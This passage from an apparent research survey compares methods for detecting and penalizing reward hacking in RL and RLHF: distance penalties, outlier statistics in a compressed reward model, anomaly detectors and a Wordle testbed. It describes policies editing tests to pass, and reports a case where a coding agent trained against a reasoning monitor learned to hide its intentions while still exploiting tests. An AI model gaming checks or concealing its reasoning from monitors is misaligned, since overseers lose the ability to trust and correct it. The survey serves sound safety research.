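If a distance tracks reward hacking, subtracting it from the reward during training should protect true reward. This test is harder than Polynomaly in one respect, because the penalty favors any exploit that the distance fails to register, whereas nothing in Polynomaly's training rewarded policies for staying close to the trusted one. Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective, but warned that the detector would have to withstand being optimized against.

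Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments, including three from Pan and colleagues. Some of the penalties use the distance between action distributions, which they could compute directly. Others use the distance between occupancy measures, for which they trained a discriminator, a classifier like the one in a C2ST. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy to collect the same number of trajectories from each.
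2. Train the discriminator to tell their state-action pairs apart. Exponentiating its log-odds gives an estimate of the density ratio, $\hat w(s,a)$.
3. Average $\hat w(s,a) - 1$ over the current policy's pairs to estimate the chi-squared divergence, $\hat\chi^2$.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each pair:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = \tilde R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\hat w(s,a)}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}$$

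5. Update the policy using the adjusted rewards.

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Step 4 divides by $\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$ because the lower bound on true reward contains the square root of the divergence. For a penalty based on KL divergence, step 4 subtracts $\lambda \log \hat w(s,a)$ instead.

In the coding example, the chi-squared penalty discourages policy B's rare exploit, editing the test, much more strongly than the KL penalty does. With $\lambda = 1$, the chi-squared penalty subtracts 10.8 from the reward for an edited test, 1.0 for a plain solution and 0.6 for a clever one. The KL penalty subtracts 2.4 for an edited test and nothing for a plain solution, and adds 0.4 for a clever one.

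Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output in the glucose simulator was close to the exact log-ratio. However, they used a policy trained with the penalty, which keeps it near the base policy. A detector for reward hacking would also have to measure policies trained without a penalty, and density ratios are harder to estimate when the distributions are far apart.

The base policies in the traffic, glucose control and pandemic environments imitate, respectively, a model of human driving, a standard insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government policies. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy there is one trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. In the RLHF experiment, the score from a larger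 reward model serves as the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
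| Action KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action chi-squared penalty | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State occupancy KL penalty | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| State occupancy chi-squared penalty | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action occupancy KL penalty | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
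| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The RLHF column has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of distance are equal when a whole response counts as one action.

Every penalty prevents most of the fall in true reward, but this alone is weak evidence for any of the distances. A strong enough penalty on almost any distance will keep a policy close to the base policy, with roughly the same true reward. Improvement over the base policy is stronger evidence, because the penalty must then allow helpful changes while blocking the exploit.

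By this standard, occupancy penalties do clearly better than action penalties in the glucose simulator. With an action penalty, the median result is slightly worse than the base policy even at the best coefficient. The state-action chi-squared penalty achieves 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the traffic simulator, action penalties do almost as well as the best occupancy penalty.

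The pandemic results leave the most room for improvement. Training with the best penalty reaches a true reward of −10.24, compared with −2.65 when training on the true reward itself. The better policies may be so far from the base policy that the penalty rules them out, or training may never move toward them because the proxy omits political cost.

The medians can also hide failures. In traffic, the standard deviation across the five runs is 22.6 thousand for the state occupancy KL penalty and 0.1 thousand or less for either action penalty. The larger figure is about what one would see if four runs succeeded and one blocked the on-ramp as badly as a policy trained with no penalty.

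Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients by looking at true reward, which a developer usually can't do. For most chi-squared penalties, they tried coefficients from 0.01 to 1 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. They report that occupancy and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients than action penalties, so a developer who has to guess a coefficient would be more likely to find one that works with those penalties.

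These experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. They show that keeping an occupancy distance small can prevent hacking, but not that policies at a large distance are usually hacking. In the traffic environment, for instance, the policy trained on the true reward also has to move away from the base policy.

### Small changes in dose and dangerous glucose levels

Measuring the distance between two policies' actions can miss serious harm, as in the glucose simulator. There, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy favors spending less on insulin. In the example from Laidlaw and colleagues, each dose is similar to the base policy's, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

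A simplified calculation shows how small differences add up. Suppose the base policy's doses vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the optimized policy's doses average 0.1 units lower but are otherwise the same. The calculation treats each dose as independent of the others and ignores the effect of glucose levels on later doses.

| What the classifier is given | Average difference, in standard deviations | Best possible accuracy |
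|---|---|---|
| One dose | 0.1 | 52% |
| Total for one day | 1.7 | 80% |
| Total for one week | 4.5 | 99% |

The average KL divergence per dose is only 0.005 nats in every row, but the patient's body responds to the accumulated shortage of insulin, which shows in glucose levels. This is why even a penalty based on states alone, not doses, improves on the base policy. Polynomaly's detectors would probably give a policy with so little divergence per dose a low score, because they compare the two policies' actions only in states that the unknown policy has reached.

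Pan and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles of the rewards reversed. Their proxy was health risk, and their true reward was the expected cost to a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved, so true reward fell. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' rewards, the same change in treatment could count as an improvement. A shift test would give the same result in both cases, because it doesn't use information about which reward is the true one.

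### General-purpose anomaly detectors

Robotics and other fields already have methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight of these methods on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a single trained policy. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault partway through new runs, with 20 runs per fault. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each fault.

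| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings shuffled across time | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | Statistics over a time window | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of normal states | 0.997 |
| All movements scaled up | Prediction of the next state | 0.927 |
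| Engine control stuck on one action | Density of normal states | 0.919 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | Prediction of the next state | 0.869 |
| Readings delayed by a few steps | Prediction of the next state | 0.697 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Prediction of the next state | 0.636 |

The scores don't carry over directly to reward hacking, because these faults change the environment and not the policy, while reward hacking changes the policy in an environment that usually works as before. The detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action had the best average, at 0.874. It detects violations of the environment's normal rules, and a car that stops on a ramp doesn't violate them. It might still react if the policy reached states where the detector's predictions were poor.

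Detection is nearly perfect when the readings look abnormal, and much harder when each reading is plausible and only its relation to the time or the action is wrong. Delayed readings, for example, are all real states of a normal flight. The glucose policy is similarly hard to detect by looking at one dose at a time. Small changes are also hard to detect. When Mittag and colleagues scaled up all movements by 15%, the prediction-based detector's AUROC was 0.608, compared with 0.927 when they scaled them up by 120%.

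The comparison has to account for time within a run. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared its scores before and after each fault. But its scores also rise toward the end of normal runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same time steps. A shift test could have the same problem if it compared the start of demonstrations with the end of a policy's runs.

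A detector with a good AUROC can also raise its alarm very late. To avoid false alarms, Mittag and colleagues set the prediction-based detector's threshold at the highest score in a set of normal data. After the fault began, the detector took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained. It never raised one for the fault that depended on the main engine.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tested general-purpose detectors on reward hacking. Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and judged that 21.3% contained hacking. Three standard anomaly detectors, which learn what normal episodes look like, had AUROCs between 0.671 and 0.712. A fourth method, which measured the KL divergence between the agent and a model trained to imitate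 expert demonstrations, had an AUROC of 0.721. This method is the closest of the four to comparing optimized outcomes with demonstrated ones.

Akter and colleagues' own combination of six detectors reached an AUROC of 0.808, but two of the six use the true reward. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value, and the other tracks the correlation between the two rewards. Removing either one lowers the AUROC more than removing any of the other four. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better a specialized detector would do when the true reward is unavailable.

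The usefulness of the imitation-based method also depends on how common hacking is. Akter and colleagues report that 69.8% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 71.2% of hacking episodes. If the scores for hacking and ordinary episodes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.721 and this catch rate would also flag about 39% of ordinary episodes. For 69.8% of its alarms to be correct, about 56% of the tested episodes would have to contain hacking. If the true share were 21.3%, only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

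## Experiments in RLHF

In RLHF, researchers can't compute true reward as they can in a simulator, so they use a substitute. Some replace the human annotators with a larger "gold" reward model. Others ask people or a strong language model to judge the responses.

### KL divergence from the pre-RL model

Developers have long monitored RLHF by tracking the KL divergence between the model in training and the model before RL. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes as this divergence grows. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to stand in for true reward, and trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons it had labeled. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-*n* selection or by RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

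True reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple formulas fit the change in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In both formulas, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ determines where true reward peaks and where it returns to its starting level. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only at the second point. The table shows both points for made-up ratios.

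| Method | $\alpha/\beta$ | KL at the peak (nats) | KL where true reward is back at the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 3 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Best-of-*n* | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| RL | 2.5 | 20 | 148 |
| RL | 3 | 55 | 403 |

For best-of-*n*, the second point is always at 4 times the KL of the peak, and for RL at about 7.4 times. But the peak's location is very sensitive to the ratio, especially for RL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward peaks after more optimization when the reward model is larger, and that RL uses far more KL than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization. A KL of 20 nats could therefore be harmless in one run and well past the peak in another.

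*InfoRM* (2024) later made the same point in a simulation with two reward models trained on the same data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy was trained against proxy reward models no larger than itself. As KL increased, the gold score fell late in training with a standard reward model but kept rising with the paper's reward model, also called InfoRM.

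Wang and colleagues note that KL adds up the changes in token probabilities without regard to what the changes mean, which is why the benign policy A has a higher KL than the hacking policy B in the coding example. They add that severe overoptimization happens even under strict KL limits.

KL has the same weakness when used as a penalty, because it suppresses good changes along with bad ones. In the InfoRM simulation, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.001 made training with the standard reward model more stable, but higher values reduced the final gold score.

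### Outliers in a compressed reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao et al.) describes the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), a statistic intended to measure shift in a space where only changes relevant to human preferences show up.

A standard reward model computes its score directly from a language model's last hidden state, which contains a great deal of information about the text. InfoRM first compresses that state into a short list of numbers, typically 128, and computes the score from the list. This list is an information bottleneck. For each response $x$, an encoder produces a normal distribution $p(s \mid x)$ over the list $s$. Training then maximizes

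$$\log \sigma\big(r(x^w) - r(x^l)\big) - \beta \sum_{x \in \{x^w, x^l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $x^w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $x^l$ is the other one, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term rewards correct predictions of human preferences. The second charges for any information in the list. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the formulas of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.)

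For example, a number with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. A number with mean 2 and variance 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.7 nats, or 0.27 after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best. Such a number remains only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty, so details that don't help to predict preferences should drop out.

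To compute MOP, Miao and colleagues compare responses from the model before and after RL:

1. Run InfoRM's encoder on both sets of responses.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the lists from the pre-RL responses.
3. Compute each RLHF response's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
4. Convert the distance to a p-value, assuming that the pre-RL lists follow a multivariate normal distribution.
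5. Flag the response if its p-value is below 0.01. MOP is the share of responses flagged.

With 128 numbers, an ordinary pre-RL response has a squared distance of about 128, and the threshold is about 168.

If exactly 1% of ordinary responses exceeded the threshold, MOP would be a powerful test. An alarm that went off when at least 16 of 1,000 responses exceeded the threshold would have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If 1% of responses were hacked and all of them exceeded the threshold, the alarm would go off about 84% of the time. At a MOP of 2%, however, about half of the responses above the threshold would be ordinary.

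The real rate could be much higher than 1%, because the analyst has to estimate the covariance. The estimate fits the responses used to compute it, so new ones look further from the mean. With 1,000 pre-RL responses and 128 numbers, about 14% of new ordinary responses would get a p-value below 0.01, even if the lists were normally distributed. With 10,000 pre-RL responses, about 1.4% would.

Miao and colleagues also make two adjustments that affect the rate. They apply a further mapping to the lists to make hacked responses stand out more, and they remove pre-RL responses far from the center so that the rest look more normally distributed. Removing these responses narrows the fitted distribution, which makes other responses look more unusual. A developer could avoid these problems by setting the threshold on held-out pre-RL responses.

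### What the outliers contain

The experiments cover four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned each one on conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and ran RL. They then generated responses to prompts from 15 datasets and asked GPT-4 which responses showed reward hacking.

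The hacked responses had much larger distances than the pre-RL responses on every model and dataset. The distances of the other RLHF responses largely overlapped with those of the pre-RL responses. Miao and colleagues show this separation in plots of the distances but do not report it as a catch rate or false-alarm rate.

When the policy trained on a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Late in training, GPT-4 also preferred the policy's responses to the pre-RL model's less often. InfoRM can thus monitor a policy that optimizes a different reward model. This makes the alarm more useful, because the policy has no direct incentive to stay close to the pre-RL responses in InfoRM's representation. However, the two reward models were trained on the same data, so they could make some of the same errors.

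How often a test raises false alarms depends partly on how much ordinary RLHF responses overlap with pre-RL ones. *InfoRM* reports an earlier experiment with the chatbot Vicuna-7B, in which GPT-4 compared responses to helpfulness prompts. It preferred the policy trained with InfoRM in 57% of comparisons and the pre-RL model in 16%. On the same prompts, the policy's measured shift stayed far below that of a policy trained on a standard reward model. At least for chat responses of this kind, a policy can improve considerably without producing many outliers.

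That experiment used an older statistic, the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the RLHF responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest pre-RL response, and adds up the distances weighted by cluster size. For the policy trained on a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The accompanying early-stopping rule halts training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. The index doesn't assume normally distributed data, but it can grow just because the analyst includes more responses.

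The choice of distance also matters. Miao and colleagues compared three distances on Llama 2 with one dataset. Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses clearly, while Euclidean distance left much overlap and cosine distance was near zero for almost all responses. Only Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much pre-RL responses vary in each direction.

### Why a standard reward model is not enough

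Miao and colleagues found no such pattern in a standard reward model's internal representation. The responses were more spread out there, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. They conclude that MOP works only with InfoRM's representation.

Their explanation is that a standard reward model keeps information unrelated to preferences. Unusual wording, topic or layout can then make a harmless response an outlier, while hacked responses may not be outliers. The compression removes much of this variation. In the 2024 tests, the outlier pattern appeared at several list lengths and compression strengths.

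A developer therefore can't add MOP to an existing reward model and has to train one with a bottleneck. The compression may also cause MOP to miss some reward hacking. If annotators can't tell a correct medical claim from a confident false one, correctness doesn't help predict their choices, so the bottleneck may discard it. The outputs of a policy that learned to make confident false claims might then shift very little in this representation.

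### How far to trust the GPT-4 labels

GPT-4 evaluated one query and response at a time, checking for severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request out of excessive caution, and drift far from the question. In one example, a user asks what soil suits a cactus. The response answers the question, wishes the user luck, and then explains how to move a succulent outdoors.

These faults were common in the models studied, but they are easy for an outlier detector to catch because a pre-RL model rarely writes such text. Subtle flattery or a convincing false claim meets none of the three criteria, so GPT-4 would label it normal. If the detector also missed it, the miss would appear in the plots as a success.

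*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by largely the same researchers, compares both kinds of label with human judgments. Two experts reviewed 200 chat responses and 200 summaries of Reddit posts, and resolved their disagreements through discussion. GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 97.5% of the chat responses. The researchers had found it hard to write instructions that let GPT-4 identify hacking precisely in the summaries, so they labeled those using outliers in InfoRM's representation. These labels matched the experts' on 95% of the summaries.

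The second figure directly measures the outlier method's accuracy, based on 10 errors in 200 cases. The range of false alarm rates consistent with it depends on how many summaries were hacked. If 20 were hacked, the method could have missed half of them and raised no false alarms, or caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 10 of the 180 normal summaries.

The experts and GPT-4 defined hacking by the same kinds of fault. High agreement between them therefore shows that GPT-4 can apply this definition to chat responses, but not that the definition covers most reward hacking.

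The choice of labeling model can also matter a lot. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of language models as reward-hacking detectors, gives false-positive rates of 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano at the same threshold. Suppose 5% of responses are hacked and a labeler catches 90% of them. About 68% of its hacking labels would then be correct at a false-positive rate of 2.2%, but only about 12% at a rate of 35.3%.

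Accuracy also depends on the type of hacking. The four stronger models in *RH-Detect* correctly classified 98–100% of reward tampering cases, but only 90–95% of style gaming and deception cases. Style gaming is closer to what RLHF on chat produces. These figures don't cover the older GPT-4 version that labeled the InfoRM experiments, but they show why a study should check its labeler against human labels.

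### Out-of-distribution scores from the reward itself

A developer who can see only a reward model's scores can't compute a distance in its internal representation. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score to this case. For two responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, it is

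$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

As with a classifier, higher energy is supposed to mean that the input is less familiar. The energy score was tested on a reward model for summaries, with text machine-translated into French, Spanish and German as the unfamiliar input. Accuracy in the table is how often the reward model picks the summary that people preferred.

| What is translated | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC of the energy score |
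|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | – |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77.1% |

The reward model is much more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts. This supports the idea that a proxy becomes less reliable when RL changes what the policy writes. But the score is poor at detecting even a change of language. At the usual threshold for such scores, set so that 95% of the English responses pass, 71.5% of the translated ones also pass.

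The energy score would probably be worse at detecting reward hacking than translated text, because translation tends to lower a reward model's confidence, while an exploit makes the model confident. Energy falls as rewards rise, and RL raises the rewards. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the energy is −1.3. If a policy finds an exploit that adds 5 to both, the energy falls to −6.3 and the pair looks more like the training data. As with a classifier's logits, adding a constant to both rewards changes the energy without changing the model's preferences.

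LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted random words to vary the amount of shift. When they changed many words, the reward model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but when they changed only a few, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. The energy score detects these mild shifts least well, and a policy in training passes through them before it reaches extreme ones.

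### Staying within the reward model's training data

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), presented at ICLR 2025, uses the text instead of the reward to identify out-of-distribution responses. It models the probability of each next token in the reward model's training data and treats a response as out of distribution when the response continues in a way that these data do not support. During training, BSPO lowers the estimated value of unsupported continuations without changing the others.

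In the BSPO experiments, out-of-distribution responses became more frequent as RL training proceeded, even with earlier methods for limiting overoptimization. This increase is direct evidence that optimization moves a policy away from its proxy's training data. BSPO made these responses less frequent and prevented overoptimization better than the methods it was compared with.

Unlike a KL penalty, BSPO does not penalize a policy for making a supported continuation far more common, which leaves room for improvement. But it also permits exploits that use behavior already present in the reward data, such as flattery.

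A support test used to flag single responses also has to account for their length. Suppose an ordinary token falls below the threshold once in 10,000 cases, independently of the others. A 500-token response then contains at least one such token about 5% of the time, and a 5,000-token response about 39% of the time. A developer would need to set separate thresholds for different lengths, or count the unsupported tokens.

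### Learning what the shift consists of

The methods so far reduce a shift to a number, but a developer who gets an alarm also needs to know what changed. IR³, a 2026 method, infers a reward that explains the change from the base model to the optimized one.

A standard result shows why this is possible. If RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ reaches its optimum, the optimized policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Solving for the reward gives

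$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The log density ratio is therefore an estimate of the reward that the policy behaves as if it were maximizing. The table applies this to the coding example, with $\beta = 1$ and $c(x) = 0$.

| | Inferred reward, policy A | Inferred reward, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain solutions | −0.85 | 0 |
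| Clever solutions | +0.87 | −0.42 |
| Edited tests | 0 | +2.40 |

A reviewer who saw this table would know at once which policy to worry about, although policy A has shifted further by most measures. Real responses don't come with such labels, so the inferred reward has to be expressed in features a person can understand. The same shift may also have several possible explanations. For example, if longer answers are also more accurate, the two models' responses may not show whether the policy learned to favor length or accuracy.

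The inferred reward describes what training encouraged, which is close to the proxy and may not resemble the true reward. Someone still has to decide whether each rewarded feature is desirable. This is easy for edited tests, but whether a more confident tone is desirable may depend on whether the confidence is justified.

Adversarial Reward Auditing, another method from 2026, builds some of that judgment into the detector by training an auditor on exploits that a search has already found. Wang and colleagues describe the auditor as a separate network that takes the reward model's last internal representation as input and learns to distinguish real human preferences from exploits. This is similar to Ribero and colleagues' comparison with a third sample, except that the third sample here consists of known exploits.

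This kind of auditor can ignore a large harmless shift because it has learned to separate exploits from good responses, rather than new responses from old ones. It can also catch exploits the pre-RL model already used. But it may miss new kinds of exploits, so the quality of the search for exploits limits how well it detects them.

### Training against the detector

Subtracting a working detector's score from the reward favors any exploit that the detector misses, as in the simulated environments.

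Suppose there are 20 equally profitable exploits and a detector recognizes 19 of them. The detector catches 95% of the hacking by a policy that picks an exploit at random. If training penalizes every alarm, the policy can switch to the remaining exploit, which would reduce the catch rate to zero. A catch rate measured before such training therefore doesn't predict the rate afterwards.

Miao and colleagues tested this kind of training with InfoRM. They reduced each response's reward by $\gamma$ times its Mahalanobis distance, a penalty they call IBL regularization. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the best value in their tests, every 10 units of distance lower the reward by one unit. MOP stayed low throughout training, but this alone is weak evidence against reward hacking, because the penalty acts on the same distance that MOP measures.

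GPT-4's comparisons of the responses are better evidence, since it did not use InfoRM's representation to make them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy with the distance penalty and how often it preferred the alternative. The rest were ties. All the policies were trained on InfoRM's reward.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts, against no penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against no penalty | Helpfulness prompts, against KL penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against KL penalty |
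|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.2% – 24.2% | 39.2% – 16.3% | 57.0% – 13.0% | 30.0% – 24.2% |
| Llama 3 | 25.8% – 20.8% | 43.6% – 17.9% | 62.4% – 16.8% | 32.0% – 26.0% |
| Mistral | 31.5% – 19.4% | 42.0% – 20.3% | 50.7% – 15.9% | 33.3% – 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.5% – 28.1% | 34.8% – 19.6% | 51.2% – 17.0% | 31.6% – 27.5% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where policies without it still showed some hacking late in training. A KL penalty was nearly as good there but did much worse on helpfulness prompts. Penalizing the detector's score seems to have reduced the hacking that GPT-4 detects, without blocking as much useful change as the KL penalty did. These results can't rule out hacking that both GPT-4 and InfoRM miss.

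Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in InfoRM's list $h$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Human comparisons give an estimate $\hat\theta$, and the true weights lie in the region where $(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \Sigma (\theta - \hat\theta) \le B$. Here $\Sigma$ describes how pre-RL responses vary, and $B$ sets the amount of uncertainty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward consistent with the data is

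$$\min_\theta \theta^\top h = \hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$$

If $h$ is measured from the average pre-RL response, the last square root is the Mahalanobis distance, up to a constant that depends on the sample size. The penalty therefore makes the policy maximize a worst-case reward, much as the chi-squared penalty did in the simulated environments. But if the bottleneck left something that matters to true reward off the list, the real worst case could be much lower.

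*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* trained the policy against an internal signal called energy loss. This is the drop in the sum of the hidden state's absolute values between the input and output of the model's final layer. Energy loss rises gradually during RL, and the paper links an excessive rise to reward hacking. In Llama models, a normalization step follows the final layer, so a policy could in principle change this sum without changing its text.

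Penalizing energy loss did improve the responses. On general chat prompts with Llama 3, human judges compared the resulting policy with one trained with a KL penalty. They preferred the energy-loss policy in 49% of comparisons and the KL policy in 19%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 gave similar results. The policy evidently did more than adjust its hidden states, although a longer or stronger training run could give a different result.

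Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a detector went wrong. Monitoring a coding agent's written reasoning revealed reward hacking better than monitoring its actions alone. But when the monitor became part of the training objective, the agent learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while still exploiting the tests. It could change the monitored text without giving up the exploit. A distance in a reward model's representation is harder to change without changing the response, but a policy can still search for exploits that stay close to ordinary responses.

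A detector used only to decide when to stop training is under much less optimization pressure, because the developer chooses among a few checkpoints and the policy is never trained on the detector's score. Miao and colleagues stopped training when MOP indicated hacking. For Llama 2 with a standard reward model, this improved results on two sets of prompts and beat training with a KL penalty. A developer who wants to penalize one detector's score during training can use a second detector only for checks.

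## False alarms from benign novelty and spurious shifts

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a detector catches hacking. A developer also needs to know how often it raises an alarm when there is no hacking. This can happen because training improved the policy, or because the two samples differ in some way unrelated to the task, such as formatting.

### Honest and hacking players in Wordle

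The most direct test on improved policies is *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It trains versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to play Wordle, where a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. After each guess, green marks letters in the right place, and yellow marks letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The true score is higher the sooner the player finds the word. The proxy gives more credit for yellow letters than for green ones. It is still a sensible proxy for ordinary play, where its correlation with the true score was 0.67.

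The game allowed only 156 words, so the exact probability of every guess could be computed. The density ratio for a whole game is the product of the ratios for its guesses. A trusted player supplied 2,000 logged games, guessing at random 15% of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing. The effective sample size (ESS) was computed for each new player as the share of logged games that still counts after reweighting them to imitate that player. An ESS below 0.05 was defined in advance as unreliable.

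The last column of the table gives the share of a player's guesses that the trusted player would almost never make.

| Player | How the author made it | True score | ESS | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | Same reward as the trusted player, new seed and settings | 0.255 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the proxy, not hacking | RL on the flawed proxy | 0.287 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Bad player | Imitated its own highest-proxy games | 0.172 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
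| Benign improver | Imitated a good scripted player | 0.527 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Retracted hacker | Imitated a script that collects yellow letters for four turns | about 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Same, for about four and a half turns | 0.207 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Mild hacker | Briefly imitated a script that collects yellow letters throughout | 0.101 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Severe hacker | Imitated the same kind of script for longer | 0.047 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

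The trusted player's true score was 0.256. The scores come from several evaluations, and the model all the players started from scored between 0.245 and 0.297 in them.

An alarm triggered by an ESS below 0.05 would flag all three hackers, but also the improver, whose true score was about twice the trusted player's. It would miss the bad player, but that matters less because the bad player's proxy score also fell, which a developer would notice.

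The model first reported as a hacker would be another false alarm, because it had learned a very different way to play that was neither better nor worse than the starting model's. Its true score at first seemed to be 0.051 below the starting model's, but when the author repeated the training twice, the differences were −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the claim that it was hacking.

ESS can easily fall low in a game with several turns because the density ratios multiply. If each turn halves the effective sample size, and the turns are independent, five turns leave $0.5^5$, or 0.03, the same as the improver's ESS. The drifted player's 0.64 over about five turns would likewise fall to 0.04 over 35 turns. The author suggests that this accumulation explains the low values but did not test it. If accumulation is the cause, an ESS alarm would flag almost any change in a long agent task.

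### A benign control at a similar distance

The hackers might have a lower ESS than the drifted player only because they were further from the trusted player. The check for this was to look for a harmless player at the same distance from the trusted player as each hacker, with distance measured by the variance of the density ratios. Changing the drifted player's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, gave a match for the hacker that solves more games. The matched player was a clear improvement on the trusted player, with a true score of 0.347. No harmless match existed for the other two hackers. At temperatures high enough to match the severe hacker's variance, for example, the drifted player solved only 24–28% of its games.

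The author then split the 2,000 logged games into 20 subsets and computed six diagnostics on each, including the ESS and the largest ratio. The ESS separated the hacker from the matched player perfectly. But the author also required each diagnostic's correlation with the estimated gap between proxy and true score to be at least 0.15 higher than its correlation with the variance, ignoring signs. None of the six passed. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44, below the 0.50 it needed.

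The "0 of 6" result is weaker than it sounds. Two of the diagnostics, the largest ratio and the variance itself, would have needed impossible correlations of 1.07 and 1.15. The others were tested on few subsets, and even with 40 data points, one per player and subset, a correlation of 0.44 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.66. The author also notes that the gap is estimated from the same reweighted games that the ESS had marked as unreliable.

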